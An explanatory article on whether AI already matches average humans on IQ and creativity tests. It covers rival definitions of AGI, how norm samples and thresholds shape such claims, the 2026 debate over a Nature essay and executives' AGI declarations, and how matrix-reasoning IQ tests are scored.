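# Claims that AI already matches the average human on IQ and creativity tests, and the problem of combining test scores into a threshold for AGI

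## From a test score to a claim about general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, most of the mental work that people do. The term usually implies ability at about the human level. A chess engine, by contrast, is narrow AI because it can only play chess. Researchers and companies roughly agree on this description but not on an exact definition, which is partly why they disagree about whether AGI already exists.

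People who think it does often point to test results. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, score above the human average on some IQ tests, some creativity tests and many benchmarks. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems.) In its plainest form, the argument from such a score to AGI has three premises:

1. AGI means human-level ability.
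2. These tests measure that ability.
3. The system scores above the average person on them.

So the system is AGI.

The conclusion follows on a charitable reading, but the argument requires five choices that the short version leaves unstated. Anyone using it has to define AGI, choose the tests and show that they have construct validity (that they measure the ability in question), and specify the population from which the "average person" is drawn. They also have to choose a rule for combining the scores if there are several tests, and set the cut-off on the combined scale at which AGI begins.

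Suppose a system scores 145, 145, 145, 70 and 70 on five tests that all use the IQ scale, where the human average is 100. Its mean score is 115, so it beats the average person if the threshold is a mean of 100. But about 98% of people would outscore it on each test where it scored 70, so it falls well short if the threshold is at least 100 on every test.

People often claim publicly that AGI has arrived without specifying a definition, a test or a threshold. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman both said that AGI was here. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them specified any of the three.

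When someone uses a test score to claim general intelligence, the list of tasks needs as much checking as the score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim chooses the set. That party can also widen or narrow it afterwards. This doesn't make the test result false, and there is a decent case for inferring general intelligence from it. If a system produces expert-grade work across a wide span of paid jobs, holding out for some further ingredient of generality can look like "metaphysics obstructing an obvious practical fact", as the paper puts it.

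### Means, percentiles and the IQ scale

"Average" can refer to the mean or the median. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of people. The median is the middle score when everyone is ranked by score. If five people score 10, 12, 14, 16 and 48 points, the mean is 20 and the median is 14. A machine that scores 17 beats four of the five people but is still below the mean, so whether it is "better than average" depends on which average is meant.

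A score's percentile is the percentage of a comparison group that scores below it. The median is the 50th percentile. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. When scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean.

The IQ scale combines these ideas. The publisher of a test first gives it to a norm sample, the group of people whose results fix what counts as an average score. The publisher then rescales the results so that this group has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. For a raw score *x*, where the norm sample has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*:

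z = (x − m) / s

IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Suppose a test has 60 questions, and the norm sample gets 36 right on average, with a standard deviation of 8. If a machine gets 48 right, then z = (48 − 36) / 8 = 1.5, and its IQ score is 100 + 15 × 1.5 = 122.5. If scores are normally distributed, the machine did better than about 93% of the people in the sample.

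Suppose the publisher had instead used university graduates as the comparison group, and they get 42 right on average with a standard deviation of 6. The machine's 48 correct answers would then give z = 1, an IQ score of 115 and the 84th percentile. Its score would be lower only because the comparison group had changed.

An IQ score therefore shows where someone stands relative to other people. It doesn't measure ability in units, so someone who scores 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Scores are also capped. A perfect 60 on the invented test converts to an IQ of 145 against the first norm sample, so any system that could answer every question would score 145, however much more it could do.

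### Where the term came from, and what it has meant since

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can stand in for human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. They didn't have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace people at tasks such as running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

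Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI research, and Goertzel thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, dates it to "2002 or so". In the book, *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin gave the name to a whole line of research. The definition that Burnell and colleagues quote from it covers systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems they didn't know about when their makers built them. It sets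 no human-level threshold. Goertzel still thinks that "the human level is an arbitrary point", as he told the journalist George Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026).

However, the link with IQ tests goes back to the choice of the new name. Goertzel liked the name partly because it echoed the g factor, the statistical factor that accounts for the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. IQ tests are supposed to measure this factor. Goertzel also had a reservation about the word "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

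OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, object that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, and that a system might be able to do valuable work yet never do it, for legal or social reasons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that the charter leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. *AGI Defined*, a news article on the Morris paper, argues that the internal combustion engine would have met the definition in the early 1900s, when agriculture was 70% of the world's work. That isn't quite fair, since an engine needs a driver and the charter does say "highly autonomous", but it does show how much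 the definition depends on what work people do. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists definitions that don't refer to ability at all, including one based on $100 billion in profits and another based on 10% growth in world GDP.

ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This follows the AI researcher François Chollet, who defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what was built into it, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise. His reason, as ARC Prize explains, is that developers can use enough training data to give a system a high level of skill at particular tasks, and its score then hides how well it would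 cope with a task they never anticipated. This bears directly on the second premise of the argument from test scores.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They check for this with tasks modelled on the tests that psychologists give to people. Their standard is one educated adult rather than the combined know-how of all educated adults, so they call it human-level AI and not "economy-level" AI.

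| Date | Source | What would count as success | Whom the system has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Gubrud, *Nanotechnology and International Security* | Usable in place of human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation | "The human brain" |
| 2001–2007 | Legg's term; book by Goertzel and Pennachin | Solves varied problems in varied contexts and learns to solve new ones | Nobody in particular |
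| 2018 | OpenAI charter | Works with high autonomy and outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | "Humans", level not stated |
| 2023 | Morris and colleagues | A scale of levels; "Competent AGI" reaches the median on most cognitive tasks | Adults who have the skill in question |
| 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | A score of 100% across ten broad cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult |
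| 2026 | ARC Prize | Acquires any skill a human can, as efficiently | "A human", level not stated |

### Which human is "human-level"?

Small differences in wording change what counts as AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares Microsoft's description of AGI (matching human performance at all tasks) with Google's (at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks) and OpenAI's. A system could match humans without outperforming them, or match them at most tasks but not all. In each description, "humans" could also mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everybody.

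Researchers who name a comparison group choose very different ones. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg's "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. METR defines AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that take months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists a stricter definition, which requires a system to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Legg also sets a higher bar, "full AGI", which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after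 minimal AGI. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and every forecast of AI's abilities but still give dates for AGI that are years apart.

The groups used for comparison are easy to mix up. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with the "Competent AGI" of Morris and colleagues. But Morris and colleagues take the median among adults who already have the relevant skill, so they would judge English writing only against people who are literate and fluent in English. If one adult in ten can program, a machine that matches the weakest of those programmers is ahead of 90% of all adults, but it has to be ahead of 95% to match the median programmer.

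*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more radical objection. It argues that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point. It also argues that people aren't general in any formal sense, since they routinely fail at things like large-scale arithmetic that are trivial for a computer. The first problem can be handled in practice by naming a group and testing it. The second point seems right, but it counts against defining generality by humans, and we can still ask whether a machine can do what people do. The alternative is a measure that doesn't refer to people, such as the Legg-Hutter score. *From AGI to ASI* describes this score as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, but no one can test a machine on all of them.

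### Breadth and level

A system's generality is separate from its level of ability. Musser gives the example of pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. The Levels of AGI framework, by Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, rates systems on both dimensions. It classes a system as general if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and as narrow otherwise, then rates its performance separately. The paper's ratings of general systems date from September 2023.

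| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Human workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
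| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, though it can do much better on some. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most other tasks.

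Morris and colleagues use the grid to sort rival definitions of AGI, placing OpenAI's at Level 4 and Legg's at Level 2. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI because they were so general, a view Morris and colleagues place at Level 1. A Level 1 system would therefore be AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition but three levels short of it by OpenAI's, even if everyone agreed about what the system can do.

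The framework doesn't settle which tasks should be used to judge whether a system is general, or whether some of them, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. It also isn't entirely consistent about the share a system must pass. In one place, passing "the majority" of a future benchmark at a given level is enough for practical purposes. A few lines later, the framework sets no percentage, but the expected share is "very high", though probably short of 100%. A system that passed 60% of the tasks would qualify under the first wording but not the second. Legg's more recent proposal, as The Decoder describes it, relies less on a fixed list. A system would have to pass all the typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it would search for weak points. If they found none after months, it would count as minimal AGI.

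It's also unclear why breadth should be all or nothing when performance is graded. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, reports this criticism from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, whose *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides generality into levels too. At the fourth level, an agent can operate across most human cognitive task domains.

By 2026 part of the same Google DeepMind group had changed the comparison. Legg, Meredith Ringel Morris and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers. In the later one, Burnell and colleagues replace the skilled adults of 2023 with the secondary-school sample, an easier standard for specialised knowledge such as coding. They also replace the single level with a profile showing what percentage of the sample a system beats on each of ten mental faculties. They say a system below the median on even one faculty is likely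 to struggle in at least some real-world situations.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate all these choices, because ARC Prize supplied the definition, the test and the human comparison. The benchmark consists of small unfamiliar games without instructions, which about 500 members of the public played for ARC Prize. For each level, the human baseline (the result the AI's is compared with) was the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so those who didn't complete it were left out. Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels when it used a harness, the software around a model during a test, that kept its earlier reasoning available from one step to the next. The best score with that harness was 99.9%, against 62.7% with a plainer one that let the model carry forward only its own notes. The system therefore beat the human baseline on a test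 built around ARC Prize's own definition of AGI, but ARC Prize still does not call it AGI. Its reason concerns the second premise, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world is more open-ended.

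## The case that human-level AI is already here

Some people who think AGI exists don't rely on average scores. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models already had generality, the part of AGI that matters, though even the best models still made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but unlike its predecessors it could follow sequences, loops and conditions that a programmer chose.

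They list five ways in which the models were general: the topics they cover, the tasks they do, the kinds of input they take (text, images, sound), the languages they use, and their "instructability". The argument depends mostly on instructability. Earlier systems did jobs that engineers had picked in advance, so Deep Blue only played chess and SYSTRAN only translated. A language model can pick up a task from a few worked examples or just a description in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. In-context learning extends the range of tasks from those in the training data to anything a user can describe. Their claim covers only information tasks that people can do, that can be put and answered in words, and that someone can score.

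The novelist Robin Sloan made a similar argument in January 2026 (quoted in Willison 2026). Sloan considers "general" the important word in "artificial general intelligence" because every earlier landmark system had a particular purpose.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are wary of exam results. When a person passes a law exam, we assume they can also do many related things. That assumption isn't safe for a model, because its developers may have tuned it to the kinds of question on the exam. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept that the models of 2023 weren't qualified lawyers or doctors, and they count this scepticism about metrics as one of four reasons why people hesitate to call the models AGI. The others are loyalty to rival theories of AI, belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic effects. Downes, who writes about learning and technology, thinks Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's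 main point has merit, but considers only the scepticism about metrics a good objection and the other three straw men.

If this argument works, it shows that AI is general, but not how well it performs. A system could learn any task from a description and still do all of them badly. That system would count as AGI if the term only means breadth, but it wouldn't be human-level.

### From breadth to human level

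*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) defends the stronger claim. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who researches data science and philosophy, wrote the essay at the invitation of *Nature*, which published it in February.

They define general intelligence as having enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means performing strongly in them. They think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they fix "enough" by clear cases: people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the essay, lists four things that they say it does not require:

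- **Perfection.** Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialism.
- **Universality.** Nobody can do every cognitive task. An octopus can control eight arms independently, and our inability to do that doesn't count against us.
- **Similarity to humans.** The brain is only one possible design for an intelligent system.
- **Superintelligence.** A system can be generally intelligent without exceeding human ability.

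The list is based on the idea that we shouldn't ask more of a machine than we ask of a person, so anything that would disqualify Einstein or your neighbour can't be a requirement for general intelligence.

The next step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we infer their understanding from how they talk, behave and solve problems. Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models and conclude that general intelligence is the best explanation of what the models do.

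It helps to write the inference in terms of odds. Let G be the hypothesis that a system has general intelligence, and E the evidence of its good answers. Then:

odds of G after E = odds of G before E × P(E | G) / P(E | not G)

P(E | G) is the probability of getting those answers if G is true, and P(E | not G) is the probability if G is false. In an invented example, the odds of G start at 1 to 1. A generally intelligent system would pass a certain exam with probability 0.9, and a system that had only absorbed similar questions would pass with probability 0.6. The ratio is 1.5, so a pass only moves the odds to 3 to 2. On a new kind of problem, the first system might still succeed with probability 0.9, but the second with probability 0.01. The ratio is then 90, so a success is strong evidence for G.

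The "stochastic parrot" objection holds that language models only recombine patterns from their training data, so they should fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that the models' successes on new problems are growing evidence against this view.

They sort the evidence into three tiers, each more demanding than the last:

1. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
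2. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make.

In February 2026 they judged that the best models had met the first two. They don't think the third is necessary, because hardly any human would pass it.

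Their evidence for the first tier was a March 2025 experiment in which another group at UC San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. In the standard set-up, as described in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a judge exchanges text with an unseen person and an unseen machine and decides which is which. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would take the machine for the human about half the time, so GPT-4.5 was more convincing than the people it competed against.

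That result is striking, but it measures how human a system seems rather than how much it can do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already warned that people tend to assume a fluent speaker is intelligent. The expert tier is better evidence because the correctness of an olympiad proof doesn't depend on how it sounds.

### Does good behaviour show intelligence?

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes many of the essay's replies to critics and has drawn objections from philosophers. One of them, Tim Maudlin, argues that a big enough look-up table could handle any typed conversation by storing a reply to every possible input, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that intelligence depends on more than behaviour. He also argues that an inference to the best explanation has to use everything we know. For example, a shopper can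 usually tell real fruit at a glance, but not if lots of people have been making convincing fakes.

The look-up table seems weaker to me than the fruit, if the target is Chen and colleagues' argument.

Chen and colleagues treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, not as its definition, so one imaginary counterexample doesn't refute them. The table would also have to be larger than the visible universe, so it can't be how a chatbot works. Maudlin accepts this, but says language models show that an unintelligent system can produce the same behaviour in less space. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The fruit example is a stronger objection. In the odds formula, P(E | not G) is higher for a machine trained on a vast amount of human writing than for a person working unaided, so the same exam answer is weaker evidence when the machine gives it.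 Treating people and machines alike ignores this difference.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the comparison also fails because we know how language models work but don't fully know how the human mind produces behaviour. Language models are statistically optimised to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and he thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour well enough without any appeal to intelligence. He says that to establish AGI, we would need behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for.

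It's hard to see how any computer program could meet that standard, since everything a program does has a mechanism behind it. A complete account of the brain's neurons wouldn't show that people lack intelligence either. Engineers can also know how they trained a model without knowing what it learned. Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, says in Johnson's account that "we do not understand why we were successful".

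Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that it is circular to test for thought using text that looks like the product of thought, because engineers built these systems to produce such text. The argument works well against the Turing-test tier but less well against the expert tier, since Salvaggio grants that code either runs or doesn't.

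The most detailed published reply is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. It is the longer version of their *Nature* letter *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that developers increasingly train on the tests or on similar data, and that models then do worse in real settings that differ only modestly from the tests. They also describe an experiment where people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident answers.

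Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that models hallucinate, or tend to present false information as true, by saying that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, and often assert them confidently. That's true, but a commenter at Daily Nous points out that a philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly where their knowledge runs out. The news experiment suggests that the models it tested were worse at this. So the objection still applies to a specific ability, knowing when you don't know, which researchers can test in newer models.

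### Learning, bodies and goals

Children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues argue that slow learning does not rule out human-level intelligence, since a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays as well as one who took one year. They add that the comparison with children leaves out the billions of years of evolution that gave the brain a head start.

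Elisa Freschi, another philosopher at Daily Nous, thinks the gap is too large for this reply. She argues that a baby recognises patterns, whereas a language model relies on a huge quantity of data. Quattrociocchi and colleagues note that Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg's 2007 definition of intelligence, and Goertzel's later account of AGI, emphasised coping with new environments and open-ended learning over performance on fixed tasks. A commenter at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thinks the machine should be limited to the energy and space a human uses, and compares current practice to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight.

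The disagreement is over whether intelligence is what you can do or how fast you can learn to do it. The two chess masters play equally well, but one learned much more slowly. ARC Prize defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so by its definition the slower learner is less intelligent. Chen and colleagues' reply only works if intelligence depends on the level reached. They could also use Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's point that a model, though slow to train, can then learn some new tasks from a handful of examples in a prompt.

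Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence does not require a body. They say people would credit intelligence to a disembodied alien that communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his. Daniel Story objects at Daily Nous that the essay starts from a human-centred definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do, and then calls it human-centred bias when critics include tasks that involve movement. His objection seems right, because the alien might well be intelligent without being able to do almost everything a human can. Chen and colleagues therefore need to use their looser definition, breadth and depth, throughout.

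*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) argues that the most distinctive human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, need invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness as well as language. Pothos and Widdows think chatbots currently fall short on embodiment and apparently on awareness.

Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't set their own goals and usually act only when a user prompts them. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when asked. Will Conner replies at Daily Nous that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively, and that their brief answer needs much more detail and argument. *Six misconceptions about large language models* argues that people who claim AGI is here confuse competence with agency, and that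 people who claim the models understand nothing make the opposite mistake. It proposes asking instead which tasks a model can do reliably.

The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question of whether AI has reached human level, partly because Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term many people associate with superintelligence or science-fiction robots. The post also describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar case, predicting that AI will combine superhuman abilities with errors few humans would make. Some supporters of the claim that human-level AI is here also accept that its abilities are uneven. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, calls the *Nature*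 essay excellent but qualifies the term with "jagged" and "operational".

### What the proofs of 2026 change

When the essay came out, the mathematical evidence was modest. Models had solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but a paper quoted at Leiter Reports said these could have been "easily dispatched by the right expert". Several of the solutions were already in the literature. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cited the mathematician Terence Tao's view that such results mainly reflected fast search and recombination of existing techniques. They added that some Erdős problems were open because they were obscure rather than deep. One commenter at Leiter Reports saw no reason to expect original proofs from language models.

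That last prediction is now out of date. In September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society relays OpenAI's account that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra generated the proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society wrote. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a well-known 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

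The Riemann proof is a good candidate for the third tier, at least in mathematics. It also greatly weakens the parrot hypothesis, because a system that could only repeat close variants of its training data would be very unlikely to help prove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for over 160 years. The proof alone doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the machine. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

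However, an AI that achieves a result in the third tier may still lack some abilities in the first two. A person who can prove a great theorem can almost certainly also follow a conversation, plan a trip and notice when a question makes no sense, but these abilities are less closely linked in AI. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check the answer.

The proofs therefore support the claim of depth more than the claim of breadth. They also don't answer Maudlin and Vannacci's objections, neither of which depends on how impressive the output is. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish the empirical criticism that a method won't work, which success refutes, from the prescriptive criticism that a system must also work in a certain way, which no test result can refute.

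### "Welcome to the AGI era"

The executives' claims of September 2026 were much less developed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model", and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He singled out Astra's ability to operate a computer (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*).

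This fell short of a formal declaration. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Asked whether OpenAI was officially announcing AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Scientific American reported that, under an agreement OpenAI and Microsoft updated in October 2025, an expert panel would have had to verify any such announcement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

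Jensen Huang of Nvidia was blunter, writing "AGI has arrived" in a post on X the following weekend that noted OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*). It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first had cited the popularity of AI agents. Because Nvidia sells those chips, Huang has a commercial interest in the claim, which is a reason to want evidence that others can check, though it doesn't make the claim false.

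Since neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game onwards. It found evidence, including results on ARC-AGI-3, for several dimensions of general intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. For the imitation game, for example, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It also concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

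The critics in Information Age disagree with Brockman for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, a prediction that anyone with access to Astra can check. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thinks the concept of AGI is too unstable to support a verdict. Her objection would remain even if Astra passed every existing test, and it applies equally to a confident claim that AGI has not arrived.

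### Moving goalposts

Supporters often accuse sceptics of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it. Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) gives the usual examples. When computers mastered chess, critics called it brute-force calculation, and when language models passed law exams, critics called them parrots.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the reverse accusation. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that supporters have weakened it to mean good results on benchmarks or economically useful work.

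The history of the term "AGI" does not fully support either side, because there was never one fixed standard for either to change. Gubrud's 1997 definition was very demanding, while Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book set no human-level threshold.

Changing a test can also be reasonable. People once took chess as a sign of general intelligence because humans who play it well tend to be good at other things. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play it well and do nothing else, so chess was a poor sign. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves class Deep Blue as narrow AI, and they say that a test needs amending if passing it isn't sufficient for AGI. Changing the test becomes unfair when a critic offers no standard in advance, or rejects every standard once a machine has met it.

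One remedy is to commit to a standard beforehand. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, drew up ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus cited the list in his response to Huang. People can still dispute the tasks or the threshold of eight, but both sides know in advance what would count.

### Which arguments need an average score?

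The arguments for existing AGI differ in how much they depend on comparing a machine with the average person.

| Argument | Main evidence | Comparison with people | Needs an average human score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig; Sloan | Range of tasks, including new ones described in a prompt | None needed for generality | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Conversation, expert-level work, scientific results | Individuals we already credit with general intelligence | No |
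| Brockman and Huang | Astra's abilities | Not specified | Not specified |
| IQ and creativity scores | Results on tests written for people | The mean or median of a comparison group | Yes |

If an IQ test has an unrepresentative norm sample, or a model has seen the questions before, only the last argument is directly weakened. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could still cite in-context learning without any IQ scores. Chen and colleagues don't need the scores either, but training-data contamination would also weaken their expert-level evidence.

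Avoiding averages makes systems with uneven abilities hard to classify. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't say how badly a system could perform across its many tasks and still count as AGI, and Chen and colleagues don't give a rule for weighing strengths against weaknesses. Suppose a model wins gold at a mathematics olympiad but is worse than most adults at recognising when it lacks the information to answer. We can't decide whether it counts as AGI by comparing it with clear cases such as Einstein and the pocket calculator. An average would give a definite answer, but only after someone had decided how many points in mathematics make up for a point lost in judgment.

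## IQ tests given to language models

IQ scores are the best-known comparison between AI and the average person, and most of the figures in the news come from one website, Tracking AI. The American journalist Maxim Lott, who runs it, gives AI systems a short online test by the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, and plots their results on the bell curve of human scores. *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), reports that by late September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that works from images were both answering all 35 questions correctly. Lott's scale converts a perfect result to an IQ of 151, which about one person in 3,000 would reach if scores follow the normal distribution.

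### How a matrix test works

The Mensa Norway test consists of matrix-reasoning puzzles, a format that the British psychologist John Raven designed in 1936. Each puzzle is a grid of nine drawings with one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing drawing from six options. The puzzles require no special knowledge and are supposed to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

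The worked example in Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has only one rule, that every box in a row contains the same shape. Harder puzzles combine several rules. Here is an invented one:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Grey circle, 1 dot | White square, 2 dots | Grey triangle, 3 dots |
| Row 2 | Grey square, 2 dots | Grey triangle, 3 dots | White circle, 4 dots |
| Row 3 | White triangle, 3 dots | Grey circle, 4 dots | ? |

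The options are (A) a grey square with 4 dots, (B) a white square with 5 dots, (C) a grey circle with 5 dots, (D) a grey square with 5 dots, (E) a grey triangle with 5 dots and (F) a white square with 4 dots.

It's easiest to take one feature at a time:

1. Each row has one circle, one square and one triangle. Row 3 already has a triangle and a circle, so it needs a square, which rules out C and E.
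2. The number of dots goes up by one from left to right. Row 3 has 3 and then 4, so it needs 5, which rules out A and F.
3. Each row has two grey shapes and one white one. Row 3 has one of each so far, so it needs another grey one. The answer is D.

Applying the rules is easy once you have them. The hard part is finding them, and the test gets harder as it goes along.

### From questions right to an IQ

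The test gives one point for each correct answer and has no penalty for wrong ones, so guessing can only help. People have 25 minutes and receive an IQ score between 85 and 145.

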